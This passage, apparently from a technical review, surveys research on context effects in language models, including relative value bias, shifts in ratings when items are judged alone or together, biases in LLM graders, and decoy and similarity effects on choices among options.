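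Other experiments tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models became more loss averse after reading about an experiment in which people were loss averse, and the number of participants, 43 or 10,583, did not significantly change the effect. GPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times the weight of gains with no research paper in its prompt, and 1.79 times after reading the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion, even though the research presented loss aversion as a bias.

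Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test relative value bias, and they included the human behaviour in the prompt, so their experiments do not show what models absorb from training text. The slot-machine prompts contain no reports of what people chose, so if models copy the bias from people, they must have learned it during training and applied it to a new list of payoffs.

Copying also does not easily explain why GPT-4 Turbo's bias nearly disappeared when each payoff had its own line. Some human-like biases can arise without human text. For example, small networks that Schubert and colleagues trained from scratch came to learn more from confirming outcomes. Human writing could still contribute indirectly. People often report two results side by side to say which was better, and a model trained on such text might learn to make that comparison whenever two numbers share a line. This would explain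 the layout effect, but nobody has tested it.

### How transformers read paired items

The design of the models could also favour local comparisons. All of these models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through attention. For each token, a component called an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one payoff leaves less for the others. A head that favoured the larger number on each line would pass on more information about local winners than about local losers.

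Some attention heads respond to scores in the prompt. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Qwen3-32B received earlier attempts at a creative writing task, each with a score of 1 or 10. Many heads attended more to the high-scoring attempts, and others attended more to the low-scoring ones. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that manipulating heads specialised for scores changes how closely a model's responses follow those scores.

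But a head that picks out the highest scores in the whole record would help a payoff-maximising player. Relative value bias would require heads that respond to the better payoff on each line even when it is low compared with the rest of the record. Neither study looked for such heads. GPT-4 Turbo chose better when payoffs were on separate lines, which fits this explanation, but it also chose better when asked to estimate payoffs first, with the same architecture and the same record. At most, the architecture makes local comparisons easier to use than averages over the whole record.

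Training small transformers on artificial payoff records would separate the effect of architecture from the effect of human text. If these models developed the bias, copying it from human writing would not be necessary to produce it. The result would depend on the training tasks, though, because a network rewarded only for choices within fixed pairs does not need to learn absolute values.

### Tuning after pretraining

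Training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant might create or strengthen the bias. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that three other biases were stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. One was the decoy effect, in which an extra option changes the choice between two others.

A later experiment found that pretraining mattered more than instruction tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each on both models' instruction data. They then measured 32 biases, which did not include relative value bias. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same tuning data, and the researchers found the same with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and training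 text, so the main comparison cannot separate these two possible sources of bias.

Both stages could matter if pretraining creates a representation and tuning makes choices depend on it. Berg and Kaiser found this pattern for their good and bad states when they compared four stages in the training of OLMo-2-32B. The direction in the activations was almost the same at every stage. In the pretrained model it had almost no effect on choices, and most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. This method also relies on comparisons, but between answers, and no experiment has connected it with how models value payoffs.

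Gemma-7b's results are compatible with such a division. With a neutral record, gemma-7b chose machines with higher relative value 61% of the time, while the four tuned models averaged 72%. But the tuned models also differed from gemma-7b in size, architecture and training text, and they saw more rounds. Hayes and colleagues did not test a tuned version of gemma-7b, which would have been a fairer comparison.

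The clearest available test would be to run HW2023a, with the standard prompt, on the same four stages of OLMo-2-32B. If the pretrained model could identify which machine in each pair paid more but showed no bias, and the bias appeared after preference training, that training would be the likely cause. If the pretrained model already chose the $18 machine over the $21 one, the cause would have to be its training text or its architecture.

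## Rating experiments: the same item judged alone and beside others

A simpler way to look for context effects is to have a model rate an item alone, then rate it again beside other items. Because the item stays the same, any change in its average rating must come from the context. Unlike a transfer test, this needs no learning phase, so the items have no past outcomes or pairings, and the relevant context is whatever is in the prompt when the model gives its rating.

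The answer is also a number instead of a choice. A wrong choice in a transfer test costs money, but a rating alone does not, and all the ratings can rise or fall together without changing the order of the items. A shift in ratings does harm only when someone compares scores from different contexts or acts on a score that the context has changed.

### Rating wins and losses

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had ten models rate how it would feel to win or lose amounts between 20p and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The prompt described a guess between two shapes, with a 50% chance of the stated win or loss and nothing otherwise. Marks and Vollberg treat the ratings as showing how models map money onto words about feelings, not as evidence that models feel anything.

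Nine of the models were chat models, tested in June 2026. Two of these, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, rated the outcomes under three conditions:

- **Single:** each prompt contained one outcome.
- **Memory:** each prompt also contained the model's earlier questions and answers.
- **Joint:** one prompt listed all 40 outcomes, 20 wins and 20 losses, and the model returned a numbered list of ratings.

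Psychologists call the first of these separate evaluation and the last joint evaluation. Marks and Vollberg note that people sometimes reverse their preferences between the two, because a quality that is hard to judge alone becomes easier to judge beside an alternative. The other seven chat models gave only single ratings. Each model completed 30 runs per condition.

Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve to the ratings, separately for gains and losses:

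rating = β · x^ρ

Here x is the amount and β is the rating of £1. Ratings of losses have a minus sign. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how fast ratings grow with the amount, since doubling the amount multiplies the rating by 2^ρ. If ρ is 1, a £10 win gets twice the rating of a £5 win. If ρ is 0.5, it gets 41% more, and if ρ is 0.2, only 15% more. When ρ is close to 0, the rating depends on whether the amount is a win or a loss, but hardly on its size.

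Single ratings were close to that extreme, with ρ between 0.01 and 0.37 across the nine chat models. For GPT-4o mini, the fitted curve puts even a 20p win at about 46 out of 50. People also become less sensitive as amounts grow, but the effect is much weaker. The standard estimate of their ρ is about 0.88, although it comes from choices between gambles, not ratings.

For the two models tested in every condition, ratings changed far more with the amount when the models had something to compare it with. The table also includes a second study, which used percentage moves in a stock's price instead of pounds. In that study, the model was not told whether it owned the stock, and it rated how it would feel to find out that it did.

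| Condition | ρ, gambling | Effect of doubling | ρ, stocks | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.16 to 0.20 | +12% to 15% | 0.26 to 0.43 | +20% to 35% |
| Memory | 0.34 to 0.56 | +27% to 47% | 0.52 to 0.68 | +43% to 60% |
| Joint | 0.87 to 0.98 | +83% to 97% | 0.98 to 0.99 | +97% to 99% |

In Kimi's fitted curves, a £1 win scored about 18 and a £10 win about 29 when each was rated alone. In the joint list, the £1 win scored about 5 and the £10 win about 42. The joint ratings track the amounts much better, but they cannot be mixed with single ratings. A £3 win scored about 13 in the list, so a program that mixed the two could rank a £1 win rated alone above a £3 win rated in the list.

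### What made the ratings straighter

Marks and Vollberg point out that joint rating changes the form of the answer as well as the context, because the model writes all its ratings in one short numbered list. They note that this alone might encourage it to spread the numbers across the scale. The ratings moved closer to a straight line even though the joint prompt told the model to treat each outcome as a separate, independent scenario.

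An even simpler explanation for GPT-5 nano is that it often copied the amount as its rating. It did this in 25 of its 30 joint runs with the gambling task, rating a £12 win +12 and a £12 loss −12, and in 13 of 30 with the stock task. Copying produces an almost perfectly straight line without any comparison between outcomes. In the remaining runs the line was steeper and, judging from the average slope, the ratings at £12 came close to the ends of the scale.

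The memory condition is better evidence that context matters, since the model still gave one rating at a time. The check for copied amounts flagged only one rating in that condition across both studies, yet the curves became straighter on average. They also varied much more from run to run. Some were straight, some were close to a step, and others rose steadily before flattening near the ends of the scale. A model that gives a small win a high rating early has little room left to rate a large one higher. In the gambling task, the history also included the model's choices between gambles. Both comparative conditions also made the prompt longer, though length alone seems unlikely to straighten the ratings.

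All of this evidence about context comes from two models. Marks and Vollberg describe it as a demonstration that the effect exists, not an estimate of how common it is.

### Gains, losses and choices

People are typically loss averse when they choose, but in the human version of this rating task they rated gains and losses about equally strongly. In single ratings, eight of the nine chat models rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, with a rating strength of 37.7 for the gain and 13.4 for the loss. The exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which rated losses more strongly than gains for amounts below about £2 and gains more strongly than losses above that.

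Comparison affected this asymmetry less consistently than it affected the curves. In the stock task, the asymmetry disappeared in both the memory and joint conditions. In the gambling task, GPT-5 nano still favoured gains at £1 when it could see its earlier ratings, and lost the asymmetry only in the joint condition. Kimi's asymmetry reversed in the joint condition, with losses counting for more than gains.

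Training a model to be an agreeable assistant might inflate its ratings of gains, so Marks and Vollberg also tested a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pretrained. Its ρ was about 0.07, and its average β was 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. Pretraining text may therefore contribute to the pattern, perhaps because people use positive words more often than negative ones. Marks and Vollberg call the result preliminary because the base model's ratings came from an earlier round with slightly different prompts, and the provider then withdrew the model.

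The models also chose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble. GPT-5 nano took the gamble in 99.9% of the trials where the gamble had the higher expected value. If it had chosen by its single ratings, it would have taken a sure £3 over an even chance of £10, because the fitted curve gives the sure win a rating of about 32, while the gamble averages about 19. Four other models also followed expected value closely, but the remaining four did so less reliably. Most models took the sure option when the expected values were equal. The fitted weight on losses relative to gains ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, whereas typical estimates for people are around 2.

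Ratings did not reliably explain choices when Marks and Vollberg tested the link more directly, by fitting a choice model that replaced money with each run's own rating curve. For the two language models that ran in every condition, this choice model clearly beat the best money-based one in only one case, Kimi in the memory condition of the gambling task. Even there, a money-based model fitted separately to each run did better, so the runs may just have differed in how money affected their choices.

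That does not mean that the models keep separate values for feelings and decisions, because a choice always puts two outcomes side by side, and the ratings also lost most of their asymmetry when other outcomes were in view. It would be fairer to compare choices with joint ratings, which are already close to proportional to money and so make nearly the same predictions.

### Can comparison both help and hurt?

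Judging items beside others brought these ratings closer to the amounts, but in the bandit tasks the comparison prompt lowered accuracy on the transfer test. Range normalisation is consistent with both results because its effect depends on which set supplies the minimum and maximum.

In the joint list, outcomes run from a £12 loss to a £12 win. A £1 win then scores (1 + 12) / 24, or 0.54, which is about 4 on the scale from −50 to +50. A £12 win scores 50, and scores rise linearly with the amount. Kimi's ratings are close to this, at about 5 for £1 and 50 for £12. The formula's scores reflect the actual amounts of money here, but not in a bandit pair, where the range covers only two machines.

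But the bandit record also contained the full range of payoffs, and GPT-4 Turbo still favoured local winners, so showing the whole range is not enough to remove the bias. How the outcomes are grouped also seems to matter. The joint rating prompt listed one outcome per line and stated no comparisons, much like the layout that put payoffs on separate lines and nearly removed GPT-4 Turbo's bias.

The two results are therefore compatible, but nobody has shown that they share a cause. Marks and Vollberg used the same 40 amounts in every joint list, so their data don't show whether a model scales its ratings to the list or just becomes more careful about money. GPT-5 nano's face-value ratings would not count as relative.

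Changing the list of outcomes would largely show whether a model normalises by range or copies the amount. In a list that ran only from −£2 to £2, a model that normalises by range would rate a £2 win at 50, compared with about 8 in the full list. A model that copies the amount would answer 2 both times. Researchers could also split the outcomes into neighbouring pairs, collect ratings within each pair, and compare the ratings across pairs, which would make the rating task much more like a transfer test.

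### Graders with other answers in view

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, and use the grades to rank or train those models. A context effect matters more in these grades than in hypothetical ratings of feelings, because people act on the grades.

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, studied graders of systems in which several models discuss a question. They first had a model answer each of 1,500 questions, then answer again after reading six replies attributed to named people. The replies were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Six graders then scored the second answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once with the replies in the prompt and once without. (Two of the six graded answers to only a third of the questions.)

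The same answers received different scores, and the direction of the shift depended on the grader. Guerra and colleagues measure the shift with a parameter γ. When all the replies are correct, showing them multiplies the odds of a higher score by e^γ, and when all are wrong, it divides the odds by the same factor. On questions about common misconceptions, γ was +0.637 for Mistral-7B, which nearly doubles the odds of a higher score when the replies are correct. For Gemma-2-9B it was −0.327, which reduces those odds by 28%. Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also had negative values, and Qwen2.5-7B's was close to zero. Because positive and negative shifts offset each other, averaging over these graders could hide most of the effect.

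A contrast effect would produce a negative γ, since an answer would look worse beside good ones and better beside bad ones. But a correct reply can also help a grader recognise a false answer, whereas a neighbouring slot machine's payoff reveals nothing about what a machine itself pays. Adding the correct answer to the prompt raised the four open models' average rating of known-correct answers from 3.91 to 4.90 and lowered their average rating of known-wrong ones from 2.32 to 1.60. Some of the movement in scores could therefore be an improvement. The opposite signs still mean that the choice of grader, and of what to show it, can change the result of an evaluation.

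### Earlier verdicts and earlier scores

A grader's verdicts on the items in a batch can become linked even when the items are unrelated. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) gave three models the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Each model accepted or rejected the proposals one after another in a single prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals immediately after a rejection and 66.6% immediately after an acceptance.

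Part of that gap arises because each proposal appears only once per batch, so after an accepted one the remaining proposals are slightly weaker on average. If the grader always gave the same verdict on a given proposal, this alone would produce a gap of 3.4 percentage points, about half of the observed 6.4. Li and Ding account for this by estimating each proposal's quality in their statistical model, and still find that an acceptance lowers the chance of another one for all three graders. The effect was much stronger in Claude Haiku 4.5, where one acceptance cut the odds of the next to roughly a third of what they would otherwise have been, and acceptances up to three proposals earlier still had an effect.

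This serial contrast resembles relative valuation, with the previous proposal as the reference point. But Li and Ding's model links each verdict to the previous verdict, not to the quality of the previous proposal. A grader that avoided long runs of acceptances would produce the same pattern without comparing proposals.

Shuffling the order and averaging the verdicts is still a sound way to find the best proposal if it stands out enough, but comparing two groups this way is riskier. Li and Ding simulated two groups with equal average quality, one of which varied much more than the other. Simple averaging ranked the more varied group higher in 83% of simulations with 30 batches and 98% with 150, so more data made the mistake more consistent. The mistake comes mainly from averaging yes-or-no verdicts, because acceptance rates do not rise in a straight line with quality. It is a mistake under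 Li and Ding's definition of quality, but not for someone who cares only about how many proposals a grader accepts.

An earlier score for the same answer has a different effect. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a random prior score, which it presented as genuine. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition than without this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores dropped the most, by 0.706 points, and its share of passing scores fell by 22 percentage points.

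The prior scores were always below the pass mark, so the experiment did not test whether a high one would raise the grade. The prior score may not have caused the lower grades, since the prompt added the attempt field at the same time. When Kapetanovic and colleagues varied the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 for one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same lowered score each time. The model may have reacted more to being told that the text had failed before than to the size of the prior score.

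A grader becomes more generous to a proposal after the rejection of a different one, but harsher on a revision after a low score for an earlier version. Both can happen because the earlier version's score appears to be evidence about the text itself, while a verdict on an unrelated proposal is not. Relying on the earlier score is a fault here because developers often want the second grade to be an independent check, though believing a colleague's score is not unreasonable in itself.

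Written reasoning did not remove this effect. On one summary graded by GPT-4.1, the score dropped by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with a prompt that required analysis of each criterion first, and 0.46 with a warning to disregard the earlier score. The warning worked better in a second task, which sorted commercial messages into three categories. With the ordinary prompt, a wrong earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% with or without the label. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is more dependable than adding a warning.

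### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Developers can have a grader score each answer alone, which avoids some of these influences, or explicitly ask it which of two answers is better. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily irrelevant style sways each method. They took pairs of answers, found which one a grader preferred, and rewrote the other to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. Across four open models, the rewriting flipped the preference in an average of about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only 9% of cases when the grader scored the answers separately.

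A scale on which most answers get the same score would also produce few flips. In a separate test with answers of equal quality, 85% to 93% of single scores were tied, compared with 2% to 7% of pairwise verdicts, even though the pairwise prompt allowed ties. But insensitivity is not the whole explanation. When one answer followed all three formatting instructions and the other broke at least one, the better answer usually got the higher single score, even after the worse one was rewritten to sound assertive. That rewrite sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two of the instructions.

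Pairwise judgement discards the size of a difference, as does range normalisation within a pair. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the average gap between two sets of answers was 0.19 points on a ten-point scale when GPT-4o mini graded them and 0.36 when GPT-4.1 mini did. Neither gap was statistically significant. In direct comparisons, the same models still picked winners, and often changed their verdicts when asked again.

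Single scores tend to crowd together, as Marks and Vollberg found with single ratings of money. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower. When the grader rated the same answer repeatedly, at least one rating in five differed from its most common score. A comparison can reveal differences that single scores miss. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) describes a grader of recorded speech that gave louder and normal versions the same average score, yet chose the louder one 59% of the time when given both. That added sensitivity is an improvement only if loudness should affect the rating.

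*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) argues for comparing answers instead of scoring them one at a time. It measures reliability from 0 to 1 by how consistently a grader's results separate one system from another. With a general scoring guide, a single grader's reliability could not exceed 0.623, however many answers it scored. When the grader instead chose the better of two answers, the limit rose to 0.986, but the order of the answers then affected its choice and had to be balanced.

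This is compatible with Tripathi and colleagues' findings, because a grader can be consistent and still wrong. For example, one that always prefers the more assertive answer will rank systems the same way every time. Pairwise grading works well when quality differences are real but small and style is controlled. Scoring each answer alone is safer when the systems being graded could gain by changing their style. Ranking three or more answers together adds another influence, since replacing the third answer sometimes reversed a grader's preference between the first two.

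## Option-list experiments: choices when an alternative is added

A model's rating of an option can shift without changing what the model would choose, so researchers can test choices directly. They offer the model the same two options twice, once by themselves and once with a third option added. If the third option is neither the best answer nor a serious competitor, there seems to be no reason for it to change the model's preference between the other two.

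### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Suppose a model sorting customer messages gives the label "lost card" a probability of 60% and "stolen card" 40%, so the odds between them are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The developer then adds "card not working" to the list, and it receives 20% of the probability. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the first two labels to fall in proportion, to 48% and 32%, which keeps the odds at 1.5. If both labels end up at 40% instead, the odds have fallen to 1 and the condition is violated.

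The condition follows from a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each option has a fixed strength v, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total strength on the list:

P(i) = v_i / Σ_k v_k

Dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels the total and leaves v_A / v_B, which does not depend on any other option.

Regularity is a weaker condition. It requires only that adding an option never raises another option's share. In the example, regularity would fail if the share for "stolen card" rose above its original 40%.

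People break these conditions in several known ways. The table shows how adding a third pair of headphones can change the odds of choosing pair A ($100, quality score 60) over pair B ($200, quality score 80).

| Effect | Third pair | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction (decoy) | $220, quality 75: worse than B in both respects, but better in quality than A | B gains on A |
| Similarity | $195, quality 79: almost the same as B | The newcomer takes buyers mainly from B, so A gains on B |
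| Compromise | $300, quality 100: makes B the middle option | B gains on A |

Breaking the condition is sometimes reasonable. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) traces the classic counterexample to the economist Gérard Debreu, who used two recordings of the same piece of music. Later writers used buses instead. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company adds an identical blue one. Luce's rule predicts a third for each, so many drivers would switch to the bus just because some buses are now blue. More likely, half still drive and a quarter take each bus, which doubles the odds of the car over the red bus.

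The attraction effect is harder to defend, because nobody should want the dominated option. However, *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) discusses an account in which a dominated option provides evidence in favour of the option that beats it. The paper also describes a "phantom" version of the effect, in which people can see the decoy but cannot choose it. A sold-out product that remains in a language model's prompt would be an example.

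### How this differs from relative value bias

A failure of independence shows that a choice depends on the current list, whereas relative value bias depends on the options that appeared together earlier. When GPT-4 Turbo picked the $18 machine over the $21 machine, no third machine was on offer, so the cause had to be the machines these two had been paired with in the record, and an option-list experiment has no such record.

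A learner can learn the wrong values without violating independence, and vice versa. The learning models that Hayes and colleagues fitted use the softmax rule, which is Luce's rule with v = exp(β · Q). Apart from the preference for the first-named option, the odds between two machines are therefore exp(β · (Q_A − Q_B)), whatever else is on the list. If the earlier pairings lead such a learner to favour the $18 machine over the $21 one, adding the $36 machine to the list would not change those odds, so the learner would satisfy independence while still preferring the worse machine. Conversely, a system could work out every machine's average correctly and still compare two machines differently when a third is on the list.

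The two weaknesses might share a mechanism in a language model, since the record and the current list are both text in the same prompt. A combined experiment could use the normal learning phase, then offer the $18 and $21 machines with and without a third. The choice between two machines would measure the effect of the record, and any change in the odds when the third is added would measure the effect of the list.

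### One added option in Jev

Jev is a decision model hosted by TypeSafe. A developer sends it a text, a question and a list of options, and it returns a probability for each option without generating any text. Its full design is proprietary, so results for Jev may not apply to chat models. Developers often compare such probabilities with a fixed threshold, for example acting automatically only when an option's probability is above 80%. This assumes that a slight change to the list would barely change that probability.

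Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this assumption with 299,463 calls to Jev 1.13.0. They pre-registered their hypotheses, materials and analysis code. Jev labelled banking queries (77 labels), other user requests (150 labels) and news stories (4 labels). For each text, A was the right label and B was the wrong label that Jev had rated highest in a preliminary run. The main analysis covers the 647 texts on which both labels received at least 5%, about a quarter of the total.

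Jev first chose between A and B, then from a list with a third label added. The outcome was the logarithm of the odds:

L = ln((P(A) + 0.005) / (P(B) + 0.005))

The small constant is needed because Jev rounds to the nearest 0.01 and often returns zero. The shift is L with the third label minus L without it. Rajput and colleagues averaged over orders with A before B and orders with B before A, so a simple preference for the earlier label would cancel out.

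Identical calls to Jev can return different probabilities, which would produce some shift even if the third label had no effect. To remove this noise, the researchers repeated each list and calculated:

squared excess = (shift)² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2

Here n₃ and n₂ are the differences between repeats of the three-label and two-label lists. The square root of the average excess is the root-mean-square (RMS) shift, which measures the typical size of the change in either direction. The table gives the RMS shift for the two main datasets, along with the average shift when the third label came last. A positive average means a shift towards the right answer.

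| Added label | RMS shift, banking | RMS shift, other requests | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the right answer | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong answer | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 |

All ten RMS shifts were statistically significant, but the smallest were only a little larger than Jev's run-to-run noise in the same comparisons, which was 0.15 to 0.17. The unrelated labels received at most 0.1% of the probability but still changed the odds. Their average shift was close to zero because they raised the odds of the right answer on some texts and lowered them on others.

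Suppose A has 70% of the probability that A and B share, so the odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33. A shift of 0.3 multiplies or divides these odds by e^0.3, or 1.35, which changes A's share to 76% or 63%. A shift of 0.52, the top of the measured range, would change it to 80% or 58%.

Jev's top choice changed much less often. Across all the banking queries, adding the paraphrase changed it 15% of the time and adding any other label changed it 5% to 6% of the time, compared with about 1% when an identical call was repeated. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The effect of the option list therefore matters most to developers who use the probabilities themselves, especially if they set a threshold with one list and apply it to another.

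### Similarity instead of attraction

Adding a label similar to the wrong answer moved the odds towards the right answer by 0.10 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.12). This is the similarity effect, in which an added label takes probability mainly from the label it resembles. An attraction effect would have moved the odds towards the wrong answer.

In the mirror-image test, adding a label similar to the right answer should, by the same logic, have lowered the right answer's probability. The average shift was +0.008, with an interval of −0.019 to +0.035. Rajput and colleagues do not treat this as proof of no effect, though the interval suggests that any average drop is small. The probability still shifted by 0.26 to 0.31 for individual texts in the main datasets.

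These results are evidence against attraction to similar labels, but they are not a full test of the decoy effect. A decoy has to be worse than its target on every attribute, and text labels have no price or quality to compare. Rajput and colleagues leave tests of dominated and compromise options for future work.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer created a version of the two-buses problem. Before the paraphrase was added, Jev gave the right answer an average probability of 65.6%. Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 49%, because the wrong answer would in effect be counted twice, but the probability fell only to 64.0%. Jev did not treat the two wordings as fully interchangeable, since it gave the paraphrase 12.4% and the original wording 23.6% instead of splitting the remainder equally. This departure from independence was useful here because the right answer lost little probability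 to a duplicate of the wrong one. A developer would still be wrong to read the original wording's drop from 34% to 24% as new evidence against it.

### Longer lists, and the order of a list

The distortion grew with the number of labels. When Rajput and colleagues padded the list with unrelated labels, the RMS shift was 0.26 with 4 options, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1 would move a 70% share to 86% or 46%, depending on its direction. On average, the padding also shifted the odds against the right answer, and accuracy over all texts fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Both effects were smaller when labels from the same subject were added first. With 255 options, the shift was then 0.80 and accuracy was 83.9%.

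Other questions in the same call had no measurable influence. The researchers added up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions, or one related to A or B, and the average probability of A changed by less than 0.0006 in every condition. So the dependence does not come from sending Jev more text. It seems to arise when Jev processes the options of one question together, although the experiment observed only Jev's outputs.

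Changing the set of options is also different from changing their order. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept every option and reshuffled the list. Jev 1.13 answered 855 of 1,700 multiple-choice questions correctly in the original order, but got 231 of those wrong in at least one of seven further orders. It got far fewer of the 855 wrong when they repeated the original order. Its overall accuracy varied by less than 1.5 percentage points between orders, because new correct answers on some questions offset new mistakes on others.

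Researchers who add an option without controlling for order could easily confuse the effect of the added option with the effect of position. Rajput and colleagues controlled for order, but position still affected the size of the shift. A label similar to the wrong answer moved the odds by 0.18 when it came first and 0.10 when it came last. The paraphrase moved them by 0.57 when it came first and 0.36 when it came last.

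### Two comparison systems and a remedy

Rajput and colleagues ran the same texts through two smaller systems. The first, Kev-4B, scores each option separately and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. For the second, they gave Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a pretrained language model, a prompt listing all the options and read off the probability it assigned to each option's name.

| | Kev-4B | Jev | Qwen readout |
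|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift from one added option | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.20 to 0.52 | 0.70 to 1.10 |
| Accuracy, 2 options | 74.7% | 72.9% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy, 255 options, unrelated padding | 57.8% | 62.7% | 49.7% |

(The accuracy figures cover only texts with two close candidates, so they are lower than those for all texts.)

Kev-4B satisfied independence almost completely, as separate scoring should ensure, but it did not choose better as a result. Every added label received its own share of the probability, and Kev-4B's accuracy fell further than Jev's as the list grew.

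The Qwen readout was the least stable, but it was also barely better than guessing between two options. A model with only a weak preference between the options may switch easily, so the result does not show that stronger language models shift as much. Qwen was also a small base model whose choices were read from its probabilities, while an application would normally use a tuned model's written answer.

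*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the same instability in language models answering survey questions. In its example, a model asked how important family is might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. When the researcher removes "not at all important", which had very little probability, the figures become 75% and 15%. The odds of "very important" against "not very important" fall from 12 to 5, a shift of about 0.88 in log-odds. These figures illustrate the pattern and do not estimate its typical size.

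A simple remedy is to ask Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This almost removed the dependence on the list. With lists of up to 128 labels, the ratio between the "yes" probabilities of A and B moved by no more than 0.02 RMS. But choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list (95% interval 7.0 to 10.5). With 128 labels, accuracy was 69.3%, against 84.9% for a choice from the same list. The pre-registered hypothesis that separate questions would fix the problem without lowering accuracy therefore failed.

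Ties explain little of the loss, since two labels shared the top score in only 3.9% of calls. More likely, seeing the alternatives helps Jev distinguish close labels, much as graders of text who compare two answers notice differences they miss when scoring each answer alone. Rajput and colleagues recommend the list when a developer needs one answer and the separate questions when scores must be comparable across lists.

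These results all come from one version of Jev and one kind of task. The measurements cost $6.79, so testing later versions would be cheap.

### Decoys and language models

Experiments on chat models have used products and job candidates, whose attributes make true decoys possible. In people, the attraction effect appears mainly when the chooser is nearly indifferent between the two original options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows why models are hard to test in this range. When one option was better in every respect, the models always picked it, regardless of position. When the options were equally good, the models picked the same position in both layouts in 42% of comparisons. An experimenter who always lists the decoy next to its target, or always puts it last, could mistake this position bias for a decoy effect.

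Itzhak and colleagues balanced the order in their 2023 experiments, which are now mainly of historical interest. They asked models to choose between two products, such as a cheap phone and a better but dearer one, then added a decoy that was worse than one of them. The product that dominated the decoy was the target, and the score was:

score = (share choosing the target with the decoy) − (share choosing it without)

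| Model | Dearer product as target | Cheaper product as target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci, pretrained | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002, tuned | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003, tuned | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| T5, pretrained | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5, tuned | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral, pretrained | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct, tuned | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4, tuned | +0.38 | +0.05 |

(GPT-4's prompt included one unrelated example choice, because without it the model sometimes declined to choose.)

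A positive score means that the decoy raised the target's share, which violates regularity. None of these models showed a clear attraction effect for both kinds of target. GPT-4 had the largest score when the target was the more expensive product, but its score when the target was the cheaper one was not statistically significant.

A model can get a negative score simply by ignoring the products. Such a model picks the target in half of the two-option questions and a third of the three-option ones, which gives a score of −0.17. DaVinci nearly always chose the last option listed, and its scores are close to −0.17. If tuning only made a model take the products into account, its score would rise towards zero without any attraction effect. Part of the apparent increase in bias after tuning could therefore be an increase in competence, although that cannot explain the clearly positive scores.

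Without a decoy, Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time, so adding a decoy could hardly raise that share. When the decoy was even more expensive, the model sometimes chose it instead.

Later experiments found more consistent effects. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters and found a significant attraction effect in both. The effect persisted when the prompt included a warning against decoys, and it was stronger when the decoy candidate differed in irrelevant attributes such as gender. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) report that decoys affected credibility ratings, and that this effect was more widespread among language models than among people.

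In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) found attraction, similarity and compromise effects in several GPT models. They also found repulsion, in which a decoy makes buyers avoid the option it was meant to help. Attraction and repulsion shift choices in opposite directions, so they could cancel out in an average over different decoys even if every decoy changed the choice.

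### Digital twins and interface agents

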